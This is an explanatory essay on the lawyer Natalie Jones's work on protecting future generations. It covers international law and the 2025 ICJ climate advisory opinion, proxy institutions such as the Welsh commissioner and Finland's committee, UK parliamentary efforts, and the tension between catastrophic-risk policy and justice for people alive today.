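# Natalie Jones on intergenerational justice and the legal protection of future generations

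## What protection does international law give future generations, and why does Natalie Jones think they need more?

Future generations are people who do not yet exist but will. Children and young people alive today are a separate group because they can already hold rights, which a parent or guardian can enforce in court. Intergenerational justice is the branch of moral and political philosophy that studies what people owe to those who live later. Lawyers work with a related principle, intergenerational equity, under which each generation should leave later ones a fair share of resources and options. Governments have referred to future generations in environmental declarations and treaties for more than fifty years, but lawyers still disagree about whether those texts give future people any rights and who could enforce them.

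Natalie Jones is an international lawyer with degrees in physics and law from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, and a master's and a doctorate in international law from Cambridge. In the Future of Life Institute's *Natalie Jones*, a short interview, she traces her interest in protecting future generations to a research project she led for a student society linked to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). That work led her to co-found the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations, an informal cross-party group in the UK Parliament. At CSER she later studied how global justice, meaning fairness between countries and peoples alive at the same time, connects with the risk of global catastrophe. She now advises on energy policy at the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a think tank. Her work there focuses on a managed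 phase-out of oil and gas production, according to IISD's *Natalie Jones*.

### Why Jones thinks politics fails future people

Her main text on the subject is Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2018), *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making*, which compares six national institutions and makes proposals for Britain. Its argument has two premises, one about how governments behave and one about what society values.

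On this account, governments neglect future people partly because of presentism (also called short-termism), the tendency of political systems to favour the present over the future. For example, a government that tightens its rules on dangerous pathogens bears the full expense now and may also lose votes. The rules lower the chance of disaster everywhere, so most of the benefit goes to people in other countries, and much of it to people who do not exist yet and have no say in the decision. Jones and colleagues conclude that we should expect market failure. Countries can use treaties to negotiate who pays, but future people have nothing to offer in return and no one to represent them.

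The three are concerned with global catastrophic risk, a term they use for the risk of an event that kills about a tenth of humanity or does comparable damage. Existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the end of civilisation, are the extreme case. They argue that nuclear war and pandemics could happen in any year and are fairly well understood by experts, while the dangers from synthetic biology, geoengineering and artificial intelligence are newer and less well understood. They take the claim about presentism from earlier work, chiefly by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, and do not test it themselves.

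The other premise is that society already considers the rights and interests of future people important. Jones and colleagues point to British arguments over the national debt after 2010, in which politicians on both sides spoke of what today's voters owe to later citizens. This is evidence of concern about the financial burden on future Britons, but it does not show that voters would pay to lower a small risk to the whole of humanity.

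Legal protection for future generations also faces a philosophical difficulty, the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a country chooses cheap coal over a slower and costlier switch to clean power. The choice alters where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after two centuries the population consists of different people from those who would have lived under the other policy. They have a damaged climate but lives worth living, and without the coal none of them would exist. If harming people means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, the choice seems to have harmed nobody.

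Jones and colleagues mention the difficulty in one sentence, citing Parfit, and add only that several theories of intergenerational justice may support their premise. This is reasonable for a paper about parliamentary institutions, since a legislature can decide to look after whoever is alive in 2200 without first settling whether failing to do so would wrong particular individuals. The question is harder for lawyers to avoid, because a legal right normally needs a holder.

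### What states have agreed

In a declaration adopted at a 1972 United Nations conference in Stockholm, states accepted "a solemn responsibility to protect and improve the environment" for present and future generations. Fry, Tuvalu's ambassador for climate change, cites the phrase to show that intergenerational equity is not a new idea. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, states tied the right to development to the needs of present and future generations. Both declarations are soft law, which means they are not legally binding.

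The UN climate convention, also from 1992, is a binding treaty, but in Article 3 its parties agreed only that they "should protect the climate system for the benefit of present and future generations". Treaty drafters usually write "shall" when they want a firm obligation. Intergenerational equity appears in the preamble of the 2015 Paris Agreement, which helps lawyers interpret the rest of the treaty but creates no obligation by itself.

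The American lawyer Edith Brown Weiss offered a theory to accompany these phrases in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989). She described the planet as a trust, with each generation both a trustee for those that follow and a beneficiary free to use what it has inherited. From this she derived three duties. Each generation must conserve options, by keeping the diversity of natural and cultural resources, and quality, by passing the planet on in no worse condition than it found it. It must also conserve access, by giving its own members fair use of the inheritance and keeping that use open to their successors.

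Brown Weiss also replied to Parfit, arguing that the rights belong to generations as groups, so it doesn't matter which individuals are born. Anthony D'Amato disagreed, and in the *American Journal of International Law* in 1990 he used Parfit's argument to deny that the living can owe future people a duty to preserve the environment. Group rights are also harder to fit into human rights law, which mostly protects individuals, and a lawyer who relies on them has to explain what a generation is and who speaks for it.

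Jones and colleagues cite Brown Weiss as part of a literature on sustainable development that had already considered how to represent future people in environmental decisions. They found that the same thinking was missing for catastrophes that new technology might cause. The treaty language is similarly biased toward the environment, since Stockholm, Rio and Paris are all environmental texts.

### Rights, duties and the power to sue

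Whether future people have rights, whether states owe duties concerning them, and who may bring a case are separate questions, and the answers can differ within a single judgment. In its 2021 climate ruling, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the state has a duty to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations, but that people not yet born do not hold basic rights. Such a duty largely avoids the non-identity problem because it doesn't require anyone to identify a victim.

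A Philippine lawsuit became famous for its ruling on legal standing, the right to bring a case in person or through a representative. In 1990 the lawyer Antonio Oposa sued the country's environment secretary in the name of his children and about forty others, and asked the court to cancel all timber licences. A trial judge dismissed the claim, but the Supreme Court revived it in *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993). It held that the children could sue for themselves, for others of their generation and for generations to come, on the basis of a constitutional right to a "balanced and healthful ecology".

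The ruling is narrower than people often assume. The children were alive and held the constitutional right themselves, so the case could have gone ahead without the claim on behalf of the unborn. The judges decided only that a court had to hear the complaint, and they did not cancel any licences. They were also applying a national constitution, so their ruling does not decide the question for other countries.

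Later courts have differed over how far to protect future generations. In *Transforming the Rule of Law*, Sulyok compared climate and environmental lawsuits across national and international courts and found judges increasingly willing to protect future generations against arbitrary treatment by present-day decision makers. *Future generations litigation and transformative changes in environmental governance* considers, among other questions, whether such cases can correct presentism, so some lawyers now hope that courts will fix a fault that Jones wants parliaments to fix from within. The European Court of Human Rights was more cautious in *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), a case that an association of older Swiss women won against Switzerland. The judges accepted that later generations will probably carry a growing burden from climate change, but they confined the state's legal obligations to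 people now alive.

The *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations* (Liebenberg, Khalfan, Sepúlveda Carmona and colleagues, 2023) make the boldest claim that future people already have rights. Seven people drafted the text at the end of a process of nearly six years, and 58 people endorsed it. A large share of the signatories are serving or former UN human rights experts, and Oposa also signed. All of them signed in a personal capacity, so the signatures commit no government.

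The drafters declare future generations entitled to every human right, individual and collective. Their main argument is that no human rights instrument contains a time limit, so the rights extend to all members of the human family, whenever they live. They also cite promises that states have already made about future generations, and general principles that they find in laws and belief systems around the world. It follows, in their view, that a state is responsible from the moment it fails to act, even before its victims exist, and that giving future lives less value than present ones is discrimination. They count as violations the development of nuclear weapons and of AI systems that threaten future people's rights. They also say states must let representatives of future victims into court.

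The lack of a time limit in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is poor evidence that the governments that adopted it in 1948 meant to bind themselves to the unborn, because they had living people in view. Liebenberg and colleagues partly concede this. They present the principles both as a clarification of existing law and as its "progressive interpretation and development", and leave the supporting sources to a separate commentary. The Aarhus Convention of 1998, a mainly European agreement, has better language. Its parties refer to the right of every person "of present and future generations" to an adequate environment, but in that article they guarantee only access to information, to decision-making and to the courts.

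### The International Court of Justice in 2025

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, gave an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. Such opinions are not binding but carry great authority. The General Assembly had requested it after a campaign by Pacific island students. In *Implications of the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on State Obligations around Climate Change*, Lalonde (2026) thanks the students for bringing attention to the rights of future generations. Both parts of the Assembly's question mentioned those generations. The Assembly asked what states must do to protect the climate for them, and what legal consequences follow when states cause significant harm.

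Three paragraphs of the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) deal directly with intergenerational equity. The judges call its relevance "undisputable" but acknowledge that participants understood it differently. They describe present generations as "trustees of humanity" who must pass on dignified living conditions, a view close to Brown Weiss's. They treat intergenerational equity as a guide to interpretation that works *infra legem*, within the law. A court may use it to choose among possible readings of a rule, but not to displace the rule or go beyond its limits.

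In practice it has to be applied through some other obligation. Every state has a duty under customary law, which arises from general practice rather than treaties, to prevent significant harm to the environment. States must exercise due diligence, and how much is enough depends on the circumstances. On the Court's reasoning, a government deciding whether to license a coal mine must take account of the interests of future generations and the long-term effects of its conduct. If it never considered them, that would presumably count against it when a court judged its diligence. The three paragraphs contain no guidance on how much weight those interests carry or when they should prevail.

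The Court wrote only briefly about who may sue. Individuals can hold a state responsible only where a particular treaty or other legal instrument gives them that power, and the Court did not discuss in that passage who might act for people not yet born.

Lawyers have read the result differently. A summary of Waswa, in *Future Generations Have ‘Interests’*, credits the Court with making those interests justiciable, meaning that judges can rule on them. This is true only indirectly, since a judge would be ruling on some other obligation and asking whether the state had considered future people in meeting it. Foster, in *Due Regard for Future Generations*, values the requirement because it gives lawyers something concrete to look for in a government's decisions, but she sees room to say that the Court underplayed the matter. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the Court recognised an old rule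 that a state must not use its territory in ways that injure others. Foster suggests that future people could be among those others. If so, the customary duty to prevent harm would already protect them, and might even forbid "manifestly excessive adverse impacts" on their interests.

Julia Sebutinde, the Court's vice-president, went further in a separate opinion, arguing that the Court should have affirmed that states owe customary obligations to future generations. International Law Blog's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations* (2026) calls her criticism justifiable. Foster reports that she relied partly on the Maastricht Principles and the UN's 2024 Declaration on Future Generations. Neither is binding, and a customary rule needs general practice that states accept as law. Her view has firmer support from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which recognised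 in 2025 that human rights have a collective side that states owe to present and future generations alike. Lawrence and Reder (2025), writing while the case was still open, had urged the Court to define intergenerational equity by reference to the human rights of future people, but it chose a weaker formula.

Humphreys argues in *Against future generations* that appeals to future generations in climate law obscure more than they explain. *In Defence of Future Generations*, a reply by the Maastricht drafter Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and two co-authors, credits the same language with "emancipatory power". A duty to consider future people now has solid support, but the view that general international law gives them a right of their own is still a minority one.

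Jones has written about the opinion at least twice, both times in relation to fossil fuels. In *What does the International Court of Justice ruling mean*, Jones (2025) argues that states are legally required to phase out fossil fuel production, and that licences and subsidies for it may be wrongful acts. IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations*, which she wrote with Lukas Schaugg and Jeffrey Qi, also covers adaptation and investment law. Neither piece discusses intergenerational equity. She does explain, however, that because states owe their climate obligations to all other states, a country has standing to sue over a breach that has not harmed it directly, provided the defendant has accepted the Court's jurisdiction. A government could therefore bring a claim whose main beneficiaries are unborn. Jones does not draw this conclusion, and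 her 2018 premise about presentism suggests a reason to doubt that governments would bring such claims, since her original concern was their focus on the short term.

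## What did Jones learn from six national institutions, and what became of her proposals?

If presentism leads governments to neglect future people, one remedy is proxy representation, in which an office or body speaks for people who cannot speak for themselves. Several countries had already tried this when Jones and two colleagues compared six such bodies to see what Britain could copy.

They looked for three signs of success. The most important is an effect on present decisions, which they define loosely because bodies with different powers have different kinds of effect. The second is clearer public debate about what the living owe to future generations. The third is longevity, since a body that lasts for one election cycle can do little for people who will live a century from now. Longevity is by far the easiest of the three to observe, and most of their conclusions are based on it.

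| Country and body | Dates | Place in government | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, Committee for the Future | 1993– | Standing committee of parliament | Research, advice, public education |
| Hungary, Commissioner for Future Generations | 2008–2012 | Independent, elected by parliament | Advice, investigation of complaints, legal enforcement |
| Israel, Commission for Future Generations | 2001–2006 | Organ of parliament | Advice, proposing bills, effective veto |
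| Scotland, Futures Forum | 2005– | Company at arm's length from parliament | Research, advice, public education |
| Singapore, Centre for Strategic Futures | 2009– | Prime Minister's Office | Research, advice, training of officials |
| Wales, Future Generations Commissioner | 2016– | Independent | Research, reviews, recommendations that a body may decline for good reason |

The entries follow Jones and colleagues' account of the institutions in 2018, except for the Welsh powers, which are taken from the Welsh Act.

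### Two strong bodies and four weaker ones

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created its commission in 2001. The commissioner had to have been out of politics for two years, and had an advisory council of scientists, intellectuals and clergy. The job covered twelve policy areas, including health, education and technology. The commissioner could propose bills and give an opinion on any bill that seemed to concern future generations. The commissioner could also ask for time to study a bill, which gave the office what Jones and colleagues call an effective veto, because a long enough delay could sink the bill. When the first commissioner's five-year term ended, nobody appointed a second. The stated reason was apparently cost, but Knesset members also complained that the commission had "too much authority to interfere in their work".

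Hungary's commissioner had to be a lawyer with expertise in environmental or nature conservation law, and could not have held office or belonged to a party in the previous four years. The constitution at that time guaranteed a right to a healthy environment. Citizens who thought something threatened this right could complain to the commissioner, who investigated and often went to court. Jones and colleagues report more than 200 substantive cases a year, many of them successful. The commissioner could also demand an end to activities damaging the environment and call on the police to back the demand.

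Hungary's separate commissioner for future generations lasted less than four years. In 2011 Fidesz, the right-wing party that had just come to power, drafted a new constitution that merged four specialist commissioners into one. The office for future generations lost most of its powers and much of its budget, though a deputy ombudsman for future generations remains. Jones and colleagues think that the commissioner's interventions against companies and the state probably created pressure to weaken the post, and that too few Hungarians may have known about it to defend it.

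Finland's Committee for the Future has much less formal power. Its 17 members are sitting MPs, with each party represented in proportion to its seats. Every four years the prime minister commissions a report on the country's future, and the committee prepares a response. Otherwise it mostly chooses its own subjects. It cannot block a bill or act on a complaint from the public. Jones and colleagues find that the government has tended to adopt its responses, but their evidence is a 2004 paper from an association of parliamentary officials, which is old and not fully impartial. They attribute the committee's long life to its wide initial support, Finland's tradition of futures studies, and its membership, since MPs can raise a matter informally with their colleagues. They also suggest that the committee has enough power to be useful without provoking anyone into closing it.

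The other three bodies also rely on persuasion. Singapore's centre trains civil servants in scenario planning and in noticing weak signals of large events, a method well suited to rare catastrophes. But one party had governed Singapore for half a century and could plan far ahead without fear of losing office, so Jones and colleagues doubted that the model would work in Britain. Scotland's forum held more than 100 events between 2011 and 2016, and Jones and colleagues found its effect on policy hard to judge.

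Jones and colleagues describe the Welsh commissioner's recommendations as binding, which overstates the law, because a public body can lawfully decline them. The commissioner oversees public bodies (initially 44) that must work towards seven national goals, which Senedd Research's *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* sets out. According to the official explanatory notes, *Sections 20 to 22*, the commissioner may review how far a body considers the long-term impact of its actions, and may then recommend a course of action. Under section 22 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, the body must take "all reasonable steps" to follow the recommendation, unless it is satisfied that it has good reason not to or decides on an alternative.

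The correction helps their wider argument, because a Welsh commissioner who could give orders and had kept the post for years would be a counterexample. Since the commissioner can only make recommendations, the office is, like the Finnish committee, one of the weaker bodies that have lasted.

### The dilemma

Jones and colleagues conclude that politicians soon get rid of bodies strong enough to protect future people, and that the bodies they tolerate may be too weak to achieve much. They choose feasible proposals because they think "a small step forward is better than no step at all", but admit that these may not be nearly enough.

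The first half of the dilemma rests on two cases. Only Israel's commissioner had a veto, and that office had a five-year mandate that would lapse unless the Knesset renewed it. In Hungary, a new governing party was rewriting the whole constitution, and the merger also included commissioners whose work had nothing to do with future generations. Resentment probably contributed to the end of both offices, but budgets and party politics can explain much of what happened. The four surviving institutions are also uneven evidence, since the Welsh commissioner had been in post for only two years when the paper came out.

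A body with hardly any power can also be short-lived if it annoys ministers and no law protects it. Jones and colleagues separately discuss a British example, the Sustainable Development Commission, which analysed government departments' plans and often disagreed with official policy but could only advise. The government abolished it in 2010. Jones and colleagues suspect that its criticism was the reason, and note that ministers could remove it easily because it had no independent basis in statute. Welsh politicians learned from this and put their own commissioner into legislation.

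How long a body lasts is also a doubtful measure of how much it has done for future people. Hungary's commissioner took on hundreds of cases in under four years, and if a court stops a polluting project in 2010, people may benefit long after the office has closed. The paper's first sign of success is an effect on decisions, and by that standard the Hungarian office may have done better than some of the bodies that outlived it. Jones and colleagues had no common measure of effect to settle this. If short-lived bodies can do lasting good, creating a strong one may be worthwhile even if the government will support it for only a few years.

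### Seven proposals for Britain

Britain adds a difficulty of its own. Parliament can repeal any statute and cannot bind its successors, so no British law could entrench a commissioner in the way a written constitution can. Jones and colleagues therefore looked for arrangements that politicians of all parties would want to keep. They made seven recommendations:

- Members of Parliament and peers should form an APPG for Future Generations, which at the time needed only ten interested parliamentarians.
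- The law should require the explanatory notes to every government bill to describe its long-term risks.
- Research institutes and think tanks that study the future, CSER among them, should set up an expert panel to advise the government.
- If Parliament ever passes a British Bill of Rights, it should include intergenerational rights, because such laws are politically hard to repeal.
- In the longer term, Parliament should create a joint committee of MPs and peers to check every government bill against the rights and interests of future generations, on the model of its Joint Committee on Human Rights.
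- Any institution for future generations should have an explicit mandate to consider existential risks from technology as well as environmental sustainability.
- Civil society groups should build strong cross-party support for these measures.

None of these bodies could stop a bill. In 2012 the philosopher Rupert Read had proposed one that could, a third house of Parliament made up of "Guardians", citizens drawn by lot like a jury. They would be able to veto new laws that threatened the basic needs and fundamental interests of future people, and to force a review of existing laws. Jones and colleagues considered the idea but rejected it because institutions with vetoes had not lasted, and because they shared another writer's doubts about choosing the members by lot.

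The objection about vetoes is weaker than it sounds, because Israel is the only example. The commissioner there was also a single official, whom MPs could easily see as an intruder. A jury of citizens might seem more legitimate, and Jones and colleagues treat legitimacy as a key to survival, but the public might equally resent 'Guardians' whom nobody had elected. Their two cases cannot show which is more likely. Still, a British government seems very unlikely to agree to such a house, and that is probably reason enough for a paper about feasible steps to leave it out.

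Jones and colleagues support the recommendation on technology, which would cover AI, by saying that only Israel's body had a mandate to consider technological risks and that the others considered only environmental ones. Their own case studies contradict this. They report that Finland's committee must cover the effects of technological development on society, and that Singapore's centre had studied automation. It is true, though, that the closest thing to existential risk they found in any of the six was a mention, in the explanatory notes to the Israeli law, of possible harm from genetic engineering and other new technology. The case for an explicit mandate still stands, because a body that is free to study technology may never examine its worst dangers.

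### The parliamentary group

The first proposal succeeded before the paper was published. Cambridge students created the APPG in October 2017, and CSER (2018) reported its launch in Parliament the following January. Labour MP Daniel Zeichner was its first chair, and seventeen other MPs and peers joined him, including the astronomer Martin Rees. Students ran the secretariat, the small office that organised the group's work.

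Sam Hilton, who took over most of that work in 2019, reviewed the results in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (2025), published under his forum name, weeatquince. The group's membership rose from 23 parliamentarians in March 2019 to 100 in January 2021, on a starting budget of about £30,000. Hilton credits the group with helping to bring about a House of Lords committee on risk management and a government promise to review how it assesses risk. He estimates that there is a 67% chance these would not have happened without the group, and that it did half of the outside work behind them.

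By 2025 Hilton had lowered his rating of their impact from high to medium. The government's risk assessments were more detailed and covered some dangers over five years instead of two, but the public risk register still left out very unlikely catastrophes such as a super-volcano. Rules on spending for long-term resilience had not changed. He downgraded a third success, the Scottish government's 2021 plan for a future generations commissioner, to low impact because a public consultation had produced mixed views and a new post looked unlikely. These are one insider's estimates of his own work, but his willingness to lower them makes them more believable.

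The group also planned a service called FutureCheck, which would have reviewed bills before Parliament for their long-term implications. This resembles the second of the 2018 recommendations, except that a small charity-funded office would have done the work instead of the government.

In early 2024 the only person running the secretariat had to stop work, and there was no money for a replacement. The group lapsed from the official register that March. It registered again in 2025 and was holding events by November. In December it held one with a similar group in the Ukrainian parliament. By then Hilton had left, and the group's interests had moved towards defence, Ukraine and scenario planning. The APPG had no powers that might cause resentment and had support from several parties, as Jones and colleagues had advised, but it still disappeared for more than a year. Their analysis dealt mainly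 with political threats to a body's survival, and less with steady funding and staff.

### Lord Bird's bill

Lord Bird, an independent peer who co-founded the *Big Issue*, the magazine sold by homeless people, tried to get much more into law. With the APPG's support, he developed a bill modelled on the Welsh Act. The first version, from January 2020 (UK Parliament, 2020), would have created a Commissioner for Future Generations for the whole United Kingdom and a joint parliamentary committee like the one Jones and colleagues wanted. It would also have required companies to consider their effect on the country's wellbeing.

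A later version would have gone further inside government by giving one minister in every department a duty to promote the interests of future generations. It would also have required the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official economic forecaster, to take them into account (UK Parliament, 2022). The Lords approved it on 4 February 2022 (Hansard, *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, 2022), and Simon Fell, a Conservative MP, took it up in the Commons, but the parliamentary session ended before MPs could debate it. Bird reintroduced the bill that summer, and it failed again.

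Both versions were private members' bills, which rarely become law unless the government finds time for them. The Lords passed one, which suggests that the idea met little hostility there, but ministers did not give it time in the Commons. Ministers introduced a British Bill of Rights in 2022 but dropped it the following year.

The Welsh office has outlasted both strong bodies in the 2018 comparison. Derek Walker, its second commissioner, began a seven-year term in 2023. In a guide to the Act, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2025) describes the post as the only one of its kind in the world.

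### A Committee for the Future

Since 2024 the main effort in Westminster has been to set up a Committee for the Future like Finland's. The chairs of the House of Commons select committees proposed one in the Liaison Committee's *Promoting national strategy* (2024), just before that year's general election. The School of International Futures' *Politicians, Future Generations and protecting Democracy*, written by an adviser to the inquiry, lists other recommendations, including an annual report on long-term trends and assessments of how policies affect different generations.

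The new Labour government accepted most of the report but rejected the proposed committee. It argued that existing committees already scrutinise each department's strategy well enough, according to the summary of the Liaison Committee's special report *Promoting national strategy* (2025). Jones and colleagues had already answered this objection by pointing out that long-term risks often fall outside any single department's remit. Bernard Jenkin, the Conservative MP who had led the inquiry, called the decision disappointing in WiredGov's *Government Response welcomed by former and current Liaison Committee chairs* (2025) and predicted that the idea "will not go away".

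Campaigners met MPs in the Commons on 17 March 2026 to revive it. Davies-Tyrie, Singh and Tully (2026), in *Why long-term national strategy is mission-critical for British democracy*, describe an informal coalition of more than twenty organisations and say that a committee could exist "within the year". This is a forecast by campaigners, and the government's last formal answer on record is its 2025 refusal. The three also list establishing an APPG as a next step, although the one Jones helped to found had returned to the register months earlier, so the two efforts may not be closely connected.

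The UK Youth Climate Coalition, a young people's group that attended the meeting, backs the committee on the condition that young people take part from the start, through youth boards or scrutiny panels (*Giving Youth a Voice in Our Future*, 2026). People in their twenties can vote and describe their own needs, but their presence would not by itself give a voice to anyone born in 2150. The young people in the coalition's survey raised mostly current concerns, such as rents, the health service, energy bills and climate change. Davies-Tyrie and her co-authors list similar ones. Neither document mentions catastrophes from new technology, which were the original reason for Jones's proposals, and a committee that took its agenda from its supporters could easily leave them out.

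## Does concern for future generations compete with justice for people alive today?

Jones and her co-authors wrote their 2018 proposals for one rich country, which can afford to spend something on people not yet born. Deciding who pays is harder for the world as a whole. If a poor country gives up cheap coal to help people in 2100, some of the poorest people alive make a sacrifice for people who may well be richer than they are.

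Five years later, in *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’*, a chapter in an introductory book on existential risk, Jones (2023) turned to inequality and its role in global catastrophe. The chapter is more about justice between people alive now than justice between generations. She does not discuss whether the two conflict, so any answer attributed to her is an inference from the rest of her argument.

### From dangerous individuals to unequal systems

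The chapter's title refers to error and terror, two ways the astronomer Martin Rees thought a few people might cause a global disaster. Researchers who alter a virus to study how pandemics start might accidentally let it escape, or a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, might spread such a virus on purpose. Jones counts this attention to individuals as a strength of early research on catastrophic risk, but it also pushes researchers towards remedies such as mass surveillance. If almost anyone might acquire a doomsday weapon, governments have a reason to watch everyone. Rees considered whether an oppressive police state might be the "least-bad safeguard", though he found the idea deeply unpalatable.

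Individuals act within institutions, which shape their incentives and opportunities. Later researchers therefore divided risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. An engineered virus is a hazard, but the number of deaths also depends on how many people it can reach (exposure) and on weaknesses such as a poor health service (vulnerability). Jones points out that exposure and vulnerability always involve social systems, even when a single person releases the virus.

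Those systems treat people unequally, so Jones wants researchers to ask how injustice helps produce a risk, who is most likely to suffer from it, and who gains or loses from the remedy. She argues that researchers who leave these questions out will misunderstand the risk and recommend less effective policies.

### What the climate example shows

Climate change is Jones's main example. According to the figures she cites, the United States produced about 25% of all carbon dioxide emissions from 1751 to 2017, and the European Union and the United Kingdom another 22%. China produced 12.7%, while India, Africa and South America produced around 3% each. Between 1990 and 2015, the richest tenth of the world's people accounted for 52% of emissions and the poorest half for 7%. On average, a person in the richest tenth emitted about 37 times as much as a person in the poorest half. The countries most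 at risk, such as Vanuatu and Tonga, have contributed very little.

The two sets of figures lead to different conclusions about who is responsible. The national totals include emissions by people long dead, so blaming a state for them assumes that it inherits responsibility from its earlier citizens. The figures for rich and poor people cover a recent period and group people regardless of country. About a fifth of the richest tenth's emissions came from citizens of China and India, where national totals can make it hard to see how much the wealthiest people emit.

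Jones thinks that researchers on catastrophic risk have mostly ignored such differences. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, describes climate change as "the aggregation of small effects from the choices of everyone in the world". On this view, climate change is a simple coordination failure in which nobody pays for the damage they do. Jones's own 2018 paper similarly explained the neglect of catastrophic risks as a market failure, so the chapter is a change of emphasis.

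How policymakers understand the problem affects the remedies they choose. Governments have built hydroelectric dams that forced poor communities off their land, and have promoted ethanol made from food crops, which raised food prices. Jones also describes obstacles that policymakers could easily miss if they think only about coordination. Investment treaties allow foreign companies to bring claims against governments that restrict fossil fuels. By 2018, developing countries were spending an average of more than 10% of their revenues on debt repayments, which left less for clean energy or flood defences. Intellectual property rights have reduced imports of solar technology into countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. She cites proposals to amend the treaties, exchange debt relief for climate action and waive some intellectual property rights.

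Jones attributes the slow progress of climate talks to the same neglect of fairness. In the 1992 climate convention, states agreed on "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which developed countries should take the lead. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets only for industrialised countries. Yet many rich governments, most prominently the United States, treated fairness as an obstacle. They wanted every country to cut emissions but did not offer poorer ones the money or technology to do so. Poorer countries refused because they thought this would threaten their development, and Jones traces thirty years of disagreement to this dispute. She advises governments to consider fairness from the start when they address newer risks.

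Kyoto fits this account poorly, because its negotiators dealt with fairness early and this helped lose them American support. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that bound only developed countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. The list of industrialised countries was also from 1992 and, as Jones acknowledges, soon looked outdated as economies such as China's grew. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, states replaced the strict division with pledges from every country. An early agreement on fairness may therefore last only if rich countries accept it and governments can revise it as economies change.

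Ord's advice is nearly the opposite of Jones's. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, quotes Ord's warning that it "would be a disaster" to put humanity's future on one side of a political divide, and reports that Ord also opposes apportioning blame. McLaughlin contrasts this with philosophical work on climate justice, where historical blame is among the main subjects, and finds that the two fields have developed largely apart. Ord's approach may suit a campaign that needs support from left and right within one country, but it is less useful in international negotiations, where, as Jones says, the countries that suffer most will raise the issue whatever researchers prefer.

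A dispute over bird flu, which Jones does not discuss, suggests that her point holds beyond climate change. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 virus with the World Health Organization (WHO), because foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Scientists everywhere lost information about a possible pandemic. Four years later WHO members agreed on a framework that covered both virus samples and access to vaccines.

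Climate change suits Jones's argument unusually well because rich countries caused so much of it. Nobody causes a volcanic eruption, so fairness in that case can only concern who is vulnerable and who pays for protection. Jones says climate change illustrates catastrophic risk in general, but lists volcanoes, nuclear weapons, biological risks and AI as areas where research on justice is still particularly needed.

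### Can concern for the future hide present injustice?

Stephen Humphreys, a law professor at the London School of Economics, argues that appeals to future people can do real damage because they allow the living to avoid "concrete urgent existing responsibilities towards those alive today" while nominally accepting duties to an abstract future. Carrillo-Santarelli and Seatzu (2024), in *The protection of future generations as a key to transform international law*, explain how this could happen, although they defend the concept. A rich state could make a vague commitment to future people and use it to evade what it owes poorer societies now. For example, it might announce a distant emissions target in the name of its citizens' grandchildren but refuse to help a poor country that floods this year. Talk of what "we" owe to "them" makes this easier, because "we" includes both an oil executive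 in Texas and a farmer in Bangladesh.

Two replies appeared in the same journal in 2023. In *In Defence of Future Generations*, Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, Ayan Garg and Shubhangi Agarwalla argue that Humphreys takes too narrow a view of how people use the idea, drawing on Indigenous law, environmental judgments and legal practice. They defend a form of it that involves solidarity "across time and space", and they want lawyers to develop it with the communities most affected. In the other reply, Peter Lawrence argues that international law must respond to the reality of future generations. Carrillo-Santarelli and Seatzu cite both replies as evidence that courts and legislatures have already based decisions on arguments about future people. Humphreys answered his critics in the same volume, in *Taking future generations seriously* (2023).

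Lawrence returned to the dispute in a 2026 post on the International Law Blog, suggesting that the International Court of Justice may have written so little about future generations because it feared appearing to favour developed countries over developing ones. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights addressed both concerns by holding that climate action should avoid "disproportionate burdens on both future and present generations". It also required states to take immediate and intermediate steps towards carbon neutrality, which makes it harder for a government to leave the most difficult cuts to its successors.

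Humphreys is right that governments can abuse the language of future generations, but they would not necessarily treat the living better without it. The sentence in the 1992 climate convention about protecting future generations also says that states should act according to their differentiated responsibilities. Rich states accepted both commitments, so a lawyer can use the sentence against a government that acknowledges only one. Demography also weakens the contrast between today's poor and future people. African Law Matters' *Future African Generations and Intergenerational Climate Justice* cites a UN estimate that 10.9 billion people will be born this century, most of them in the Global South and particularly in Africa.

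Some conflict remains. A government cannot spend the same money on both treating malaria this year and lowering a small chance of catastrophe in 2100. Jones says that policies to reduce catastrophic risk can and should also produce fairer outcomes. Her climate examples make this plausible for some policies, but she doesn't show that it is always possible. Much depends on who pays. If rich countries pay a poor one to build solar plants instead of coal plants, its citizens need not suffer for the sake of people in 2100.

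Emily Jones of Newcastle University, a different scholar from Natalie Jones, argues in *No future for future generations* (2025) that when international environmental lawyers refer to future generations, they have in mind only some humans and no other species. She wants to reshape the concept, partly through Indigenous thought. In a shorter version of the argument, MOTH's *Why doesn’t the law care about more-than-human future generations?*, she calls the exclusion of animals "species chauvinism" and contrasts it with the Māori concept of *whakapapa*, roughly genealogy, which connects people with land and other living things.

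Her main legal precedent is a 2018 case in which 25 young Colombians sued government bodies over harm to the Amazon. Colombia's Supreme Court recognised the Colombian Amazon as a holder of rights and ordered an intergenerational pact to reduce deforestation. Emily Jones takes the ruling to include nonhumans among future generations, but in the passage she quotes, the judges list animals and plants separately, alongside people not yet born. Wider protection would also create new conflicts, for instance between preserving a forest and the interests of farmers who want to clear it.

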